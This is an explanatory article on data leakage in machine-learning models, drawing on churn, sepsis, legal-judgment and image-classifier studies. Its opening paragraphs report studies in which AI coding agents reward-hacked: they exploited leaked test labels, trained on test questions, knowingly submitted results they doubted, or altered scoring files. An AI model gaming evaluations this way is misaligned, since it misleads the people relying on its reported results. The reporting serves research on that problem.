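The agents tried to improve their score on a public test set. The file contained the test labels, but the instructions allowed the agents to use them only through the scoring program. Prasad and colleagues then scored each submission on hidden data without the shortcut.

Two language models judged the runs and classed 57.1% as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. The rate was 82.5% when rows shared a source, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips. Half the runs included a rule that warned against leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts. The rule lowered the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each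 experiment as they logged it didn't help.

The 57.1% may include submissions that didn't cheat deliberately, because the judges' instructions also covered bad solutions reached through ordinary optimisation. A regression that simply absorbed the shortcut could have counted. What the agents wrote is better evidence of deliberate exploitation. Among runs that both judges had flagged, a further language-model judge found that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% of its flagged runs and submitted the result anyway.

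In a preliminary trial of five runs, Prasad and colleagues removed the rules against specific ways of cheating and had Claude train small language models for a coding test. Claude cheated in four of the runs, in several of them by training on the test questions, and one run scored 99.4%.

Agents may also be able to change the scoring itself. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) distinguishes this from training on held-out data. When all the files in a workspace could be changed, scripted attacks of both kinds succeeded. Each defence on its own stopped only one kind, and stopping both required a combination.

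A regression only weighs the columns it receives, so someone must already have put the leak in the table. An agent can introduce a leak itself by opening another file, averaging outcomes by user or building new columns. In an early trial by Bao and colleagues, a Claude model built count features from a leaking column. A check that traced each feature back to its source columns caught the leak.

An agent can also respond to information that a regression cannot use. In the September runs, one sentence about the prediction date was enough to stop the leaks. Column names may help too. When Bao and colleagues disguised the names of the leaking columns, their simple feature-selection program chose the same columns as before. A small language-model agent used a leaking column in three of five runs with the original names, and in all five valid runs with disguised or meaningless names. There were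 too few runs to be confident, but the results suggest that the agent sometimes recognised a leaking column by its name and left it out.

The churn team can also read the feature names, so it can notice "cancellation call logged" and ask when the company fills it in. If team members realise that the column will be empty on the prediction date and keep the model for its score anyway, they are gaming the specification themselves.

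## Whether ordinary testing reveals a leak

A team that doesn't question the column's name won't find the leak with the usual test on randomly held-out rows. In the 10,000-subscriber example, the model that uses the cancellation flag is about 98.6% accurate on those rows too, because the flag is as complete there as in the training rows.

### Why held-out rows confirm the leak

A test score estimates how well a model will do on new rows from the same source as the test rows. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) states that this estimate is meaningful only if the held-out rows resemble the rows the model will be used on. Rows held out at random resemble the rest of the finished table, not the live data on the prediction date.

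Testing on more data makes the accuracy estimate more precise but no less inflated. The standard error is about 0.26 percentage points with 2,000 held-out rows and about 0.03 with 200,000. The estimate approaches 98.6%, which is correct for the finished table but 8.6 points too high for live customers. Cross-validation, which splits the table several ways and averages the scores, also overestimates live accuracy.

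Baygin and colleagues warn that repeating an invalid split can give a stable score for the wrong task. In their example, researchers cut each person's brain recording into segments and split the segments at random, so the model is tested on people it has already seen. Researchers can fix this by keeping all of a person's segments in either the training set or the test set, but splitting the finished churn table differently doesn't fix the flag, because the leaked information is in the rows themselves.

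### Splitting by time

A stricter test is to train the model on data from January to May and test it on June. This is closer to how the company will use the model, and it exposes some leaks that a random split hides. Suppose a competitor cuts its prices in June and draws away customers on one plan. With a random split, the model learns about this from the June training rows and then scores well on the June test rows. A time split prevents this because the training data ends in May. *Don't Push the Button!* cites a study of IT operations data in which random splits gave misleadingly higher scores than time splits.

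A time split doesn't reveal the leak in the cancellation flag either. Every past month's table was finished after the month ended, so the flag is set for about 95% of churners in each one. A rule learned from January to May works just as well on June, and accuracy is again 98.6%. The split keeps rows from later months out of training, but it doesn't remove values that were added to a row after its month ended.

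The test would reveal the leak if the company had saved a copy of its customer table on 1 June and scored the model on that copy. The flag would be empty, and the AUC would be 0.50.

| Leak | Random split | Time split, finished tables | Time split, June table saved on 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation flag filled in after every month | Missed | Missed | Exposed |
| June rows used in training | Missed | Exposed | Exposed |
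| Churn rate of each postcode, calculated from all months before the split | Missed | Missed | Exposed |

A time split on finished tables could reveal the leaky flag only if the records arrived slowly. If call records took several weeks to reach the database, the newest month would have fewer flags than earlier months, and the model would score lower on that month.

A published study of hypertension shows how ordinary testing can miss a leak. Its prominent model was meant to predict who would develop hypertension within the next year, but its features included the use of blood-pressure drugs. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021), a published comment on the study, identified the flaw. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, also describes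 the case. The developers had followed good practice by testing the model on unseen data from the following year, and its AUC was very high. The test didn't expose the leak because taking blood-pressure drugs indicates hypertension as strongly in the second year as in the first.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* that the feature is illegitimate because the model wouldn't have this information about a new patient, and because the prediction is trivial if a doctor already knows that the patient takes such drugs.

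*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure, produced on purpose. The researchers used MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, to predict which patients would die in hospital. Their only features were diagnosis codes, which staff finalise for billing after the patient is discharged or dies. They split 422,534 admissions by date and removed from the test data any patient who also appeared in the training data. A logistic regression still had an AUC of 0.976, and its strongest predictors included codes for brain death and cardiac arrest. MIMIC-IV shifts its dates to protect patients' identities, so the split may be only roughly chronological. A strictly chronological split would probably have missed the leak too, because staff finalised the codes after discharge or death in every year.

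### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields. Together, the reviews identified 294 papers affected by leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound, partly because most reviewers checked only the papers, not the code or data. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews in 30 fields and 648 affected papers.

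These totals don't give a rate, because the reviews chose their papers differently. One review in law found errors in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. Most of the errors are also of a different kind from the cancellation flag, which is an illegitimate feature. Only seven of the 41 reviews report illegitimate features, and many more report missing test sets or faulty separation of training and test rows. Kapoor and Narayanan also count test sets that don't represent the population of interest as leakage, but *Don't Push the Button!* classifies them as biased evaluation.

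Ramadan and colleagues come closest to measuring how often studies use features recorded after the outcome. They reviewed 100 highly cited prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same hospital stay, 37 (40%) used that stay's diagnosis codes as features, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The figure covers one family of databases, and none of these surveys covers the models that companies build for themselves.

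Two 2026 papers describe features that overlap with the label's definition, as "days since last top-up" does at the prepaid operator. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reports that many studies predict kidney disease from the laboratory values that define it. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, finds that studies use as inputs the answers to the questionnaire that determines the label.

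Peer review often can't find a leak either. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined political science papers in which complex models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the leaks, and according to Princeton University, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. Scanning code finds other leaks. *Don't Push the Button!* cites a scan that detected leakage in about 30% of 100,000 public code files, but notes that the scan didn't account for what each program was for. Code alone can't show when a company fills in a column.

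### How much common mistakes inflate a score

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured how five common mistakes affect test AUC. For each comparison, Sharma fitted the same kind of model twice on the same split, once correctly and once with the mistake. Testing each mistake on six public and two artificial datasets, with three kinds of model and five random splits, gave 600 pairs.

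| Mistake | How Sharma introduced it | Average change in AUC (points) | 95% interval | Datasets with a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoding before the split | Replaced a meaningless category with its average outcome, counting test rows | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 | 8 of 8 |
| Feature selection before the split | Added at least 150 columns of noise, then picked the best columns (25 at most) using all labels | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 | 7 of 8 |
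| Duplicates | Copied 20% of the test rows into the training data | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 | 7 of 8 |
| Scaling before the split | Standardised columns using all rows | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 4 of 8 |
| Imputation before the split | Filled gaps with medians from all rows | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 | 2 of 8 |

The three mistakes that raised the score gave the model access to test labels. The other two used only the test rows' features, and their effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

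Target encoding is common in churn work, where analysts might replace each customer's postcode with the churn rate there. If a postcode has five customers and the analysts calculate the rate before splitting the data into training and test sets, a test customer's own outcome makes up about a fifth of the rate. Smaller categories should therefore leak more. With logistic regression, Sharma found a rise of 5.87 points with about two rows per category, 2.87 with five, 1.24 with ten and 0.61 with fifty.

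The effects also varied by type of model. Duplicates raised the AUC of random forests, which average many decision trees, by 2.55 points but that of logistic regression by only 0.65. Feature selection added more for logistic regression, about 2.5 points compared with 0.74 for random forests. The dataset mattered too. Target encoding added 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs and almost nothing on a wine dataset, where the AUC without the leak was already close to 1.

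Sharma did not test features recorded after the outcome, proxies for the label or splits by time, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much a column like the cancellation flag inflates a score. In the 10,000-subscriber example, adding the flag to "usage fell" raises the AUC by 29 points, about twelve times the largest average effect in the benchmark.

### Sepsis predictions that come after the doctor's

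Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, which sells hospital record systems, released a model that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. One feature was whether the patient had been prescribed antibiotics. Kapoor and colleagues call using this feature an error because doctors typically prescribe antibiotics after diagnosing sepsis.

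In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well the model identified sepsis before clinicians acted. They had its scores for 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they used the highest score from before a chosen moment. The clinicians' orders they considered were for fluids, antibiotics, blood cultures and lactate, a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis.

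| Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole stay, until discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Also before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Also before an order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Also before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Also before an order for a blood culture or lactate | 0.49 |
| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 |

The results for antibiotics alone and for lactate alone fell between those for blood cultures and fluids. Before any order, the model did no better than chance. At the hospital's alert threshold, it had flagged 20% of the sepsis cases by then, and 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

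Part of the drop occurs because earlier predictions are harder and use less data. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before any order, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The 0.06 difference is better evidence than the full drop that Epic's model relied on what clinicians had already done.

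In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals fit to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems.

| AUC for scores from before... | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
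| First antibiotic order | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| First culture order | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| First lactate order | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Earliest of the three orders | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The new model's performance hardly drops when the test stops at the first order. However, clinicians were receiving its alerts, and the study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could help make its prediction come true. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results, but the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the launch, which suggests that any effect was small.

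Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by hiding the scores from clinicians. Over 198,494 visits, the second version had an AUC of 0.89 by the same general definition of sepsis. The AUC didn't fall when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. This is weak evidence, because their definition already dated sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so the extra cutoff probably removed few scores.

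Lactate isn't part of that definition, and counting only scores from before the first lactate order cut the AUC to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance didn't degrade significantly. The cutoff may have lowered the AUC without any leak, by leaving a sicker group whose members were harder to tell apart. That would fit the rise in a second measure from 0.24 to 0.38, since this measure tends to be higher when sepsis is more common among the patients counted.

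The first version's use of antibiotics counts against the view that the fault lies in the data. The antibiotic order was in the record when the model used it, so the feature met the time condition. It was illegitimate because the hospital wanted a warning before the doctor suspected sepsis. Critics of the measure of success would point out that the AUC was calculated over the whole stay, so predictions made after the doctor suspected sepsis could still raise the model's score.

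### Ways to look for a leak

**Implausibly high scores.** An AUC of 0.97 should make a churn analyst suspicious, because Han and colleagues' careful model of KKBox subscribers reached 0.901. This check takes no extra work, but it misses weaker leaks. Suppose that instead of the cancellation flag, the table had a column named "transferred to retention team", filled in during the month for 200 churners and 20 stayers. If this column is independent of "usage fell" given the outcome, adding it raises the AUC from 0.69 to 0.75, which the team would probably welcome. In deployment the column is empty, so the AUC returns to 0.69.

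A model can also score high without a leak. At MetroHealth, the second sepsis model reached an AUC of 0.90 before any clinician's order, higher than the 0.87 the first model reached using those orders.

Most modelling software can rank features by their importance to the model. The cancellation flag would rank first by a wide margin, but that alone wouldn't show that it is a leak. "Usage fell" would also dominate in the rebuilt table, because it is the only useful feature there. Somebody still has to check when the company fills in the cancellation column.

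A leak spread over many columns is harder to see. In Ramadan and colleagues' random forest, the top two features were codes for palliative care and for an instruction not to resuscitate, which a doctor would recognise at once as leaks. But few people would think to question the code for a superficial injury to the cornea, which ranked 17th in their boosted-tree model. They suggest that clinicians document minor conditions when a patient is stable, so the code indicates a low risk of death.

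Training a separate model on each feature takes little time and gives the cancellation flag an AUC of 0.97. The "transferred to retention team" column is a weaker leak and scores only 0.60, below "usage fell", so a team that looked only at AUC would miss it. Its precision reveals the leak, because 91% of the customers marked in that column left.

This test misses leaks that appear only when two columns are combined. Suppose a table built in July contains the date each subscriber joined and the number of monthly bills they have received. Neither column predicts much by itself, but a subscriber who joined twenty months ago and has received only nineteen bills has probably left. Testing each source of data separately can catch some of these leaks. Ramadan and colleagues found that diagnosis codes alone outperformed published models that also used the rest of the patient's record.

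A timestamp audit with a cutoff of 1 June would reject the cancellation flag, because for the 950 churners who have it, the latest record it is based on is from June. The audit would also reject "transferred to retention team" and any bill counts that included June, however little they affected the score. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the database stored each value, because other dates can mislead. For example, hospitals mark some diagnoses as "present on admission", but staff add the mark only after assigning the codes.

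An audit needs timestamps, which some data lack. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) reports that diagnosis codes generally have none. An audit also misses information recorded before the prediction but too late to be useful, such as the antibiotic order or the subscriber's call on 30 May to give notice.

Written notes can have both problems. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a paper on intensive care, recommends checking that every note was written before the prediction time and searching for language about decisions already made, such as a move to comfort care. It also recommends repeating the analysis without the last 24 hours of each stay, and again without the last 48, though this may discard some of the most informative notes.

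Before launch, the company can score its current subscribers on 1 June, store the scores without acting on them, and compare them with who has left by the end of the month. The flag-only model would fail on the first day because it would give every subscriber the same score. The regression with both features would predict about 64 churners in total, which should look odd to a company that usually loses about 1,000 a month. By the end of June, the team would also know how far each model's AUC had fallen below its test AUC.

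Kapoor and Narayanan say small-scale deployment is one of the most common recommendations for finding leaks in commercial models. Kapoor and colleagues think checking whether predictions come true tests a business application better than a checklist does. Silent scoring has an advantage over a small campaign because the campaign's offers would change which customers leave.

Testing the model on live data can be slow, because the prepaid operator would have to wait at least 180 days to confirm that a subscriber had churned. It also doesn't identify the leaky column. If the model with "transferred to retention team" scored 0.69 instead of the expected 0.75, the team might assume that its customers had changed. Comparing the columns in the training table and the live data would help, because "transferred to retention team" has 220 entries in the training table and none in the live data. The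 team can check that on the first day, without waiting for any outcomes.

Silent scoring can't catch a feature that is available in deployment but comes too late to be useful. The University of Michigan was already using Epic's first model on live patients, and the model's AUC over the whole stay was still 0.87. Kamran and colleagues found the weakness only when they excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. A silent test would likewise count it as a success if a churn model flagged the subscriber who gave notice on 30 May. To learn whether the model gives any early warning, the company would have to exclude everyone who had already given notice and test the model on the rest.

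## What the model learns when the leaky feature is removed or constrained

A team that knows the cancellation flag leaks can remove it in two ways, with very different results. It can keep the fitted model and blank the flag at prediction time, or it can delete the column and fit a new model.

### Blanking and retraining

Blanking the flag doesn't change live predictions, because the flag is already empty for every live subscriber. The regression fitted to both the flag and "usage fell" still gives a score of 2.5% to the 1,500 customers whose usage fell and 0.3% to everyone else, because it treats an empty flag as strong evidence that a customer stayed.

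Blanking the flag is still useful as a test. If the team blanks it in held-out rows of the finished table and scores them again, the regression's AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.69, which is what it will achieve on live customers if no other column leaks. Removing a feature to see what depended on it is called an ablation.

Retraining without the flag leaves usage as the only feature, so the model's scores return to the correct 33.3% and 5.9%. Its AUC is now 0.69 both on the finished table and in deployment.

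The regression is an easy case because it learned the full effect of falling usage alongside the flag, and only its constant was wrong. A neural network may not have learned the legitimate signal at all, as in the XOR theorem. One popular repair, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the last layer. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this assumes the network has learned both signals, and that nobody has justified this assumption theoretically.

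Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found that retraining only the last layer of a network is sometimes enough. One experiment trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in photographs with four added visual cues, such as a coloured tint, each of which matched the animal 95% of the time. Alavi then retrained on images with randomised cues and measured accuracy on the combination of misleading cues that the network handled worst. Retraining the whole network gave 71.3%, but retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%. In a second experiment, on photographs of birds, the network had already been trained on a large, general image collection, and retraining the last layer alone gave 95.7%, compared with 98.2% for full retraining. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude from their own tests that repairs to particular layers have to suit the dataset and the type of network. A churn team can usually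 avoid the problem by refitting the whole model, which takes little computation for a customer table.

### When a proxy takes over

Suppose the finished table also has a column called "account notes edited", which is set if somebody changed the customer's notes during the month. It is set for 800 churners and 180 stayers. Staff edit the notes when they handle a cancellation, so the column is a proxy for the flag, even though its name sounds harmless.

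The notes column can look irrelevant while the flag is in the table. If the two columns are independent given the outcome, a small tree like the one described earlier splits on the flag and stops, because also splitting on the notes would not change any predictions. Any measure of feature importance for that tree would then give the notes column a score of zero.

When the team deletes the flag and retrains, the tree splits on the notes column instead. It predicts that 980 subscribers will leave and 9,020 will stay. It is right about 800 of the first group and 8,820 of the second, for an accuracy of 96.2%. On the prediction date nobody has edited any notes yet, so the model gives every subscriber a score of 2.2% and predicts that nobody will leave, which makes it as useless as the flag-only model.

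The regression again ranks cases in the same order, but its probabilities change. The table shows its scores on the prediction date, assuming each leaky column is independent of usage given the outcome.

| Regression | Usage fell | Usage steady |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted with the flag | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Retrained without the flag, with "account notes edited" | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| Retrained without either | 33.3% | 5.9% |

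With the notes column, both scores are still below the 16.4% at which an offer pays for itself, so the company would contact nobody.

The proxy also looks less suspicious than the flag did. On its own it has an AUC of 0.89 on the finished table, slightly below the 0.901 that Han and colleagues' careful model of KKBox subscribers reached. The team might attribute the fall in accuracy from 98.6% to 96.2% to the leak's removal and take it as a sign that the repair had worked.

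insideAI News' *Ask a Data Scientist* (2014) gives an example of a less obvious proxy. A software company's churn table included the name of the customer service representative. One representative took over the accounts of customers who had already said they would leave, so that name predicted churn very well but was useless for new customers. Deleting a cancellation flag would have left this column in place.

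### Two hundred giveaway phrases

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*. They tried to predict whether employees would win claims at the UK Employment Tribunal. The only documents available in bulk were the published judgments, which judges write after deciding the case. A forecast made before the hearing couldn't use them, so the whole source has the same fault as a customer table built in July.

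The data cover 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, the model received a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 words or word fragments. Language models wrote both from the judgment, with instructions not to state the outcome in the summary. The model had to classify each claim as a win (39.5% of claims), a loss (48.8%) or any other result (11.7%), such as an order for more evidence. A language model labelled the 32,030 training claims, and a legal expert labelled the 1,128 test claims. No judgment had claims in both sets.

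Two law PhD students specialising in employment law also read the inputs for the test claims. At least one of them thought the text revealed the outcome in 289 claims (25.6%), despite the instructions to leave it out. Nearly all the standard classifiers did better on those claims than on the rest.

The best simple model used the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases as features. The researchers asked a language model, DeepSeek, which of these phrases could reveal the decision, without showing it the outcomes or the classifier's weights. It picked 200, including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". A law professor and a PhD candidate then independently judged a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%, little better than chance.

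Watson and colleagues used the list in three experiments. They measured performance by Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each of the three outcomes and then averages the three scores. The maximum is 100.

| Experiment | Phrases in training | Phrases in testing | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Giveaways alone | 200 | 200 | 56.07 |
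| Giveaways masked only at testing | All 5,000 | 4,800 | 60.85 |
| Retrained without giveaways | 4,800 | 4,800 | 61.62 |

Predictions from the giveaways alone scored higher than the human specialists, who scored about 51 from the same text. But removing the giveaways and retraining lowered the score by only 0.65 points. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use giveaways when they are available but still find genuine legal signals without them.

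#### Real signal or remaining leaks

Leaks among the other 4,800 phrases could explain the small loss equally well. When the cancellation flag was removed, accuracy on the finished table also fell only slightly because the retrained tree used the notes column instead, yet that tree had no real signal.

The tribunal data probably still contains leaks. If the professor is right about which phrases are giveaways, DeepSeek misclassified nearly half the sample. The phrases also overlap, so after "claimant failed to" is masked, a phrase that starts one word later remains unless DeepSeek flagged it too. And a judge who has decided against a claimant may choose and order the facts to support the decision, which masking phrases cannot undo.

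The small drop from masking at test time is also weak evidence. When many features carry the same information, removing some of them changes few predictions because the model can still use the rest. Alavi demonstrated this by adding eight redundant cues to the cat and dog photographs. The network relied on all eight, but randomising one cue at a time and checking for changed predictions detected none of them in three of five runs. Measuring how far the network's scores moved detected every cue.

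Some of the remaining signal is almost certainly real, because the type of claim is known before the hearing and some types may succeed more often than others. "Unauthorised deduction from" strongly predicted a win and counted as a giveaway, but it seems legitimate, since a lawyer would describe a claim for unpaid wages that way. The 56.07 for giveaways alone may therefore include some legitimate prediction, and the 61.62 probably includes some leakage.

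The experiment can't separate the two. The differences are also small for a test of this size: if the scores were simple accuracies, 0.65 points would be about seven of the 1,128 claims. Documents written before the decision would be a better test, but the tribunal's claim and response forms are mostly closed to researchers. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights that used such documents and found lower performance. They add that these documents may lack legitimate information that the court later considered, so the drop can't be attributed to leakage alone.

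### Why removal can make a model worse

Removing a feature can lower accuracy even if it contains nothing that the other features lack. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved this for linear models with more features than training rows. Their smallest example has two legitimate features, z₁ and z₂, and a spurious one, s:

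- The target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂.
- The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a fixed number.
- The only training row has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

Many sets of weights fit this row exactly. The fitting method returns the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do in such problems. Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, for a sum of squares of 4. With s, it can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, for a sum of 2.

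The second model predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. It in effect gives z₂ a weight of α, although z₂ was zero in the only training row. The true weight is 2, and the model without s gives z₂ a weight of 0. Deleting s therefore makes predictions worse if α is 1.5, which is much closer to 2 than 0 is, and better if α is −1. In general, deletion hurts when α is between 0 and 4, and the training row doesn't show whether α is in that range.

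A second example shows how deletion can increase reliance on another spurious feature. The target is now y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the two spurious features are s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. In the only training row, z₁, s₁ and s₂ all equal 1, the other features are 0 and y is 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights gives z₁, s₁ and s₂ a weight of 2/3 each. If the analysts delete s₂, the weights on z₁ and s₁ rise to 1. This makes the model 50% more sensitive to s₁ and moves its implied weight on z₂ from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2.

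Khani and Liang found similar effects in networks trained on real photographs. The task was to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature recorded whether they were wearing earrings. The network was trained on 1,000 labelled photographs.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
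| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by only one point, but it rose by 26 points for one group and fell by 11 for another. In a version with hair colour as a second spurious feature, deleting it lowered accuracy for the earrings-only group from 37.0% to 33.3%.

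This result explains little of the subscriber example. With 10,000 rows and two or three columns, only one set of weights fits best, so there is no choice among equally good weights for the deleted feature to influence. Accuracy falls when the team deletes the flag because the flag contained extra information about who had left. Khani and Liang also found, in an experiment with handwritten digits, that the gap between the two models shrank as they added training data. The result matters more for a company with thousands of columns and few customers. But the model would rely on the notes column in place of the deleted flag however many customers the table had.

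### Models that switch shortcuts

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, measured how image classifiers switch from one shortcut to another. They built a set of pictures in which a network had to tell city cars from country cars. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. An ordinary network was 97.6% accurate on pictures with the same mix of backgrounds and objects. Its accuracy was about 15 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11 points lower when only the object was, and 69 points lower when both were.

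Li and colleagues then tried four repair methods that require labels showing which training pictures contain a shortcut. When both shortcuts were labelled, the methods reduced the network's reliance on both. When only one was labelled, every method increased the network's reliance on the other, and the accuracy loss from the unlabelled shortcut became 1.2 to 3.9 times as large. In the worst case, rebalancing the pictures by object eliminated the loss from misleading objects but increased the loss from misleading backgrounds from 15 points to 60.

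Alavi explains the pattern with an additive rule, proved for a simple linear model. Each feature pushes the prediction towards or away from the right answer with a fixed strength. Suppose the legitimate signal has strength 3, shortcut A has strength 4 and shortcut B has strength 2.

| Row | Nothing neutralised | B neutralised | A neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleads, B happens to be right | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
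| Both mislead | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

A prediction is correct when its total is positive. Neutralising B makes correct predictions wrong on the first kind of row, because B had been cancelling part of A's error. Rows in which both mislead improve, but not enough to be predicted correctly. Alavi proves that neutralising more shortcuts never makes the worst case worse, although it can make particular groups worse off. Removing the strongest shortcut first can be enough, as it is here. Similarly, in experiments with the bird photographs, randomising the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only a watermark was misleading, but raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%.

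The rule helps assess a warning in insideAI News that removing the obvious leaks may worsen the effect of undetected ones. In the subscriber example, removing the flag makes the model rely more on the notes column, but its live scores still improve. For customers whose usage fell, they rise from 2.5% or less to 9.3%, against a true rate of 33.3%. Both leaky columns are empty on the prediction date, so both push every score down, and neither cancels the other's error. Removing either one therefore brings the scores closer to the true rates, but the team may then stop and leave the other in place.

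Testing may not reveal that another leak remains. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers usually judge a repair by accuracy on data without the shortcut they meant to remove. If the notes column is still filled in on that data, a model that has switched to using it will pass the test.

### Forcing the effect to run one way

The analysts can limit how the model uses a feature instead of deleting it. Many boosted-tree programs let them require that the predicted risk never falls as a feature's value rises. This prevents odd results, such as a lower predicted risk for customers with more complaints.

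The analysts would naturally constrain the cancellation flag so that a logged call can only raise the predicted risk of leaving. This doesn't change the fit, because the unconstrained regression already multiplies the odds of leaving by about 1,900 when the flag is set. The constrained model has the same 98.6% accuracy on the finished table and the same useless scores on the prediction date. The opposite constraint, that a call can only lower the risk, would force the flag's weight to zero, which is equivalent to deleting the flag.

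Constraining the direction of a feature's effect can affect a leak only if the leak makes the feature predict in an implausible direction. In Ramadan and colleagues' hospital data, for example, the code for a minor eye injury predicted survival. The cancellation flag and the notes column both predict in the plausible direction, so the constraint would not affect them.

#### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case in which it made sense to correct a feature's direction. Its models predicted which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The data came from the records of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died.

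The model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. This pattern was real in the records, because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might discharge the patients who most needed care.

The same pattern had appeared in a 1990s project where neural networks were the most accurate models. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients. Caruana and colleagues wanted an accurate model that people could inspect. Their model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression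 and 0.849 for boosted trees. A doctor can look at the asthma term and set it to zero or make it positive without changing the other terms. The curves also showed similarly suspect effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, both of which appeared to lower the risk.

This repair is reasonable for asthma because asthma differs from the cancellation flag in two ways. The hospital knows about a patient's asthma when it decides whether to admit them, so the column has the same values when the model is used as it did in training. Doctors also know from other evidence that asthma's effect should be the opposite of what the model learned.

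Editing one term may even be better here than deleting the column and retraining. Caruana and colleagues note that removing a feature and refitting the model would change the remaining curves, because the features are correlated. The table also includes wheezing and chronic lung disease, so a refitted model could attribute some of the benefit of intensive care to them.

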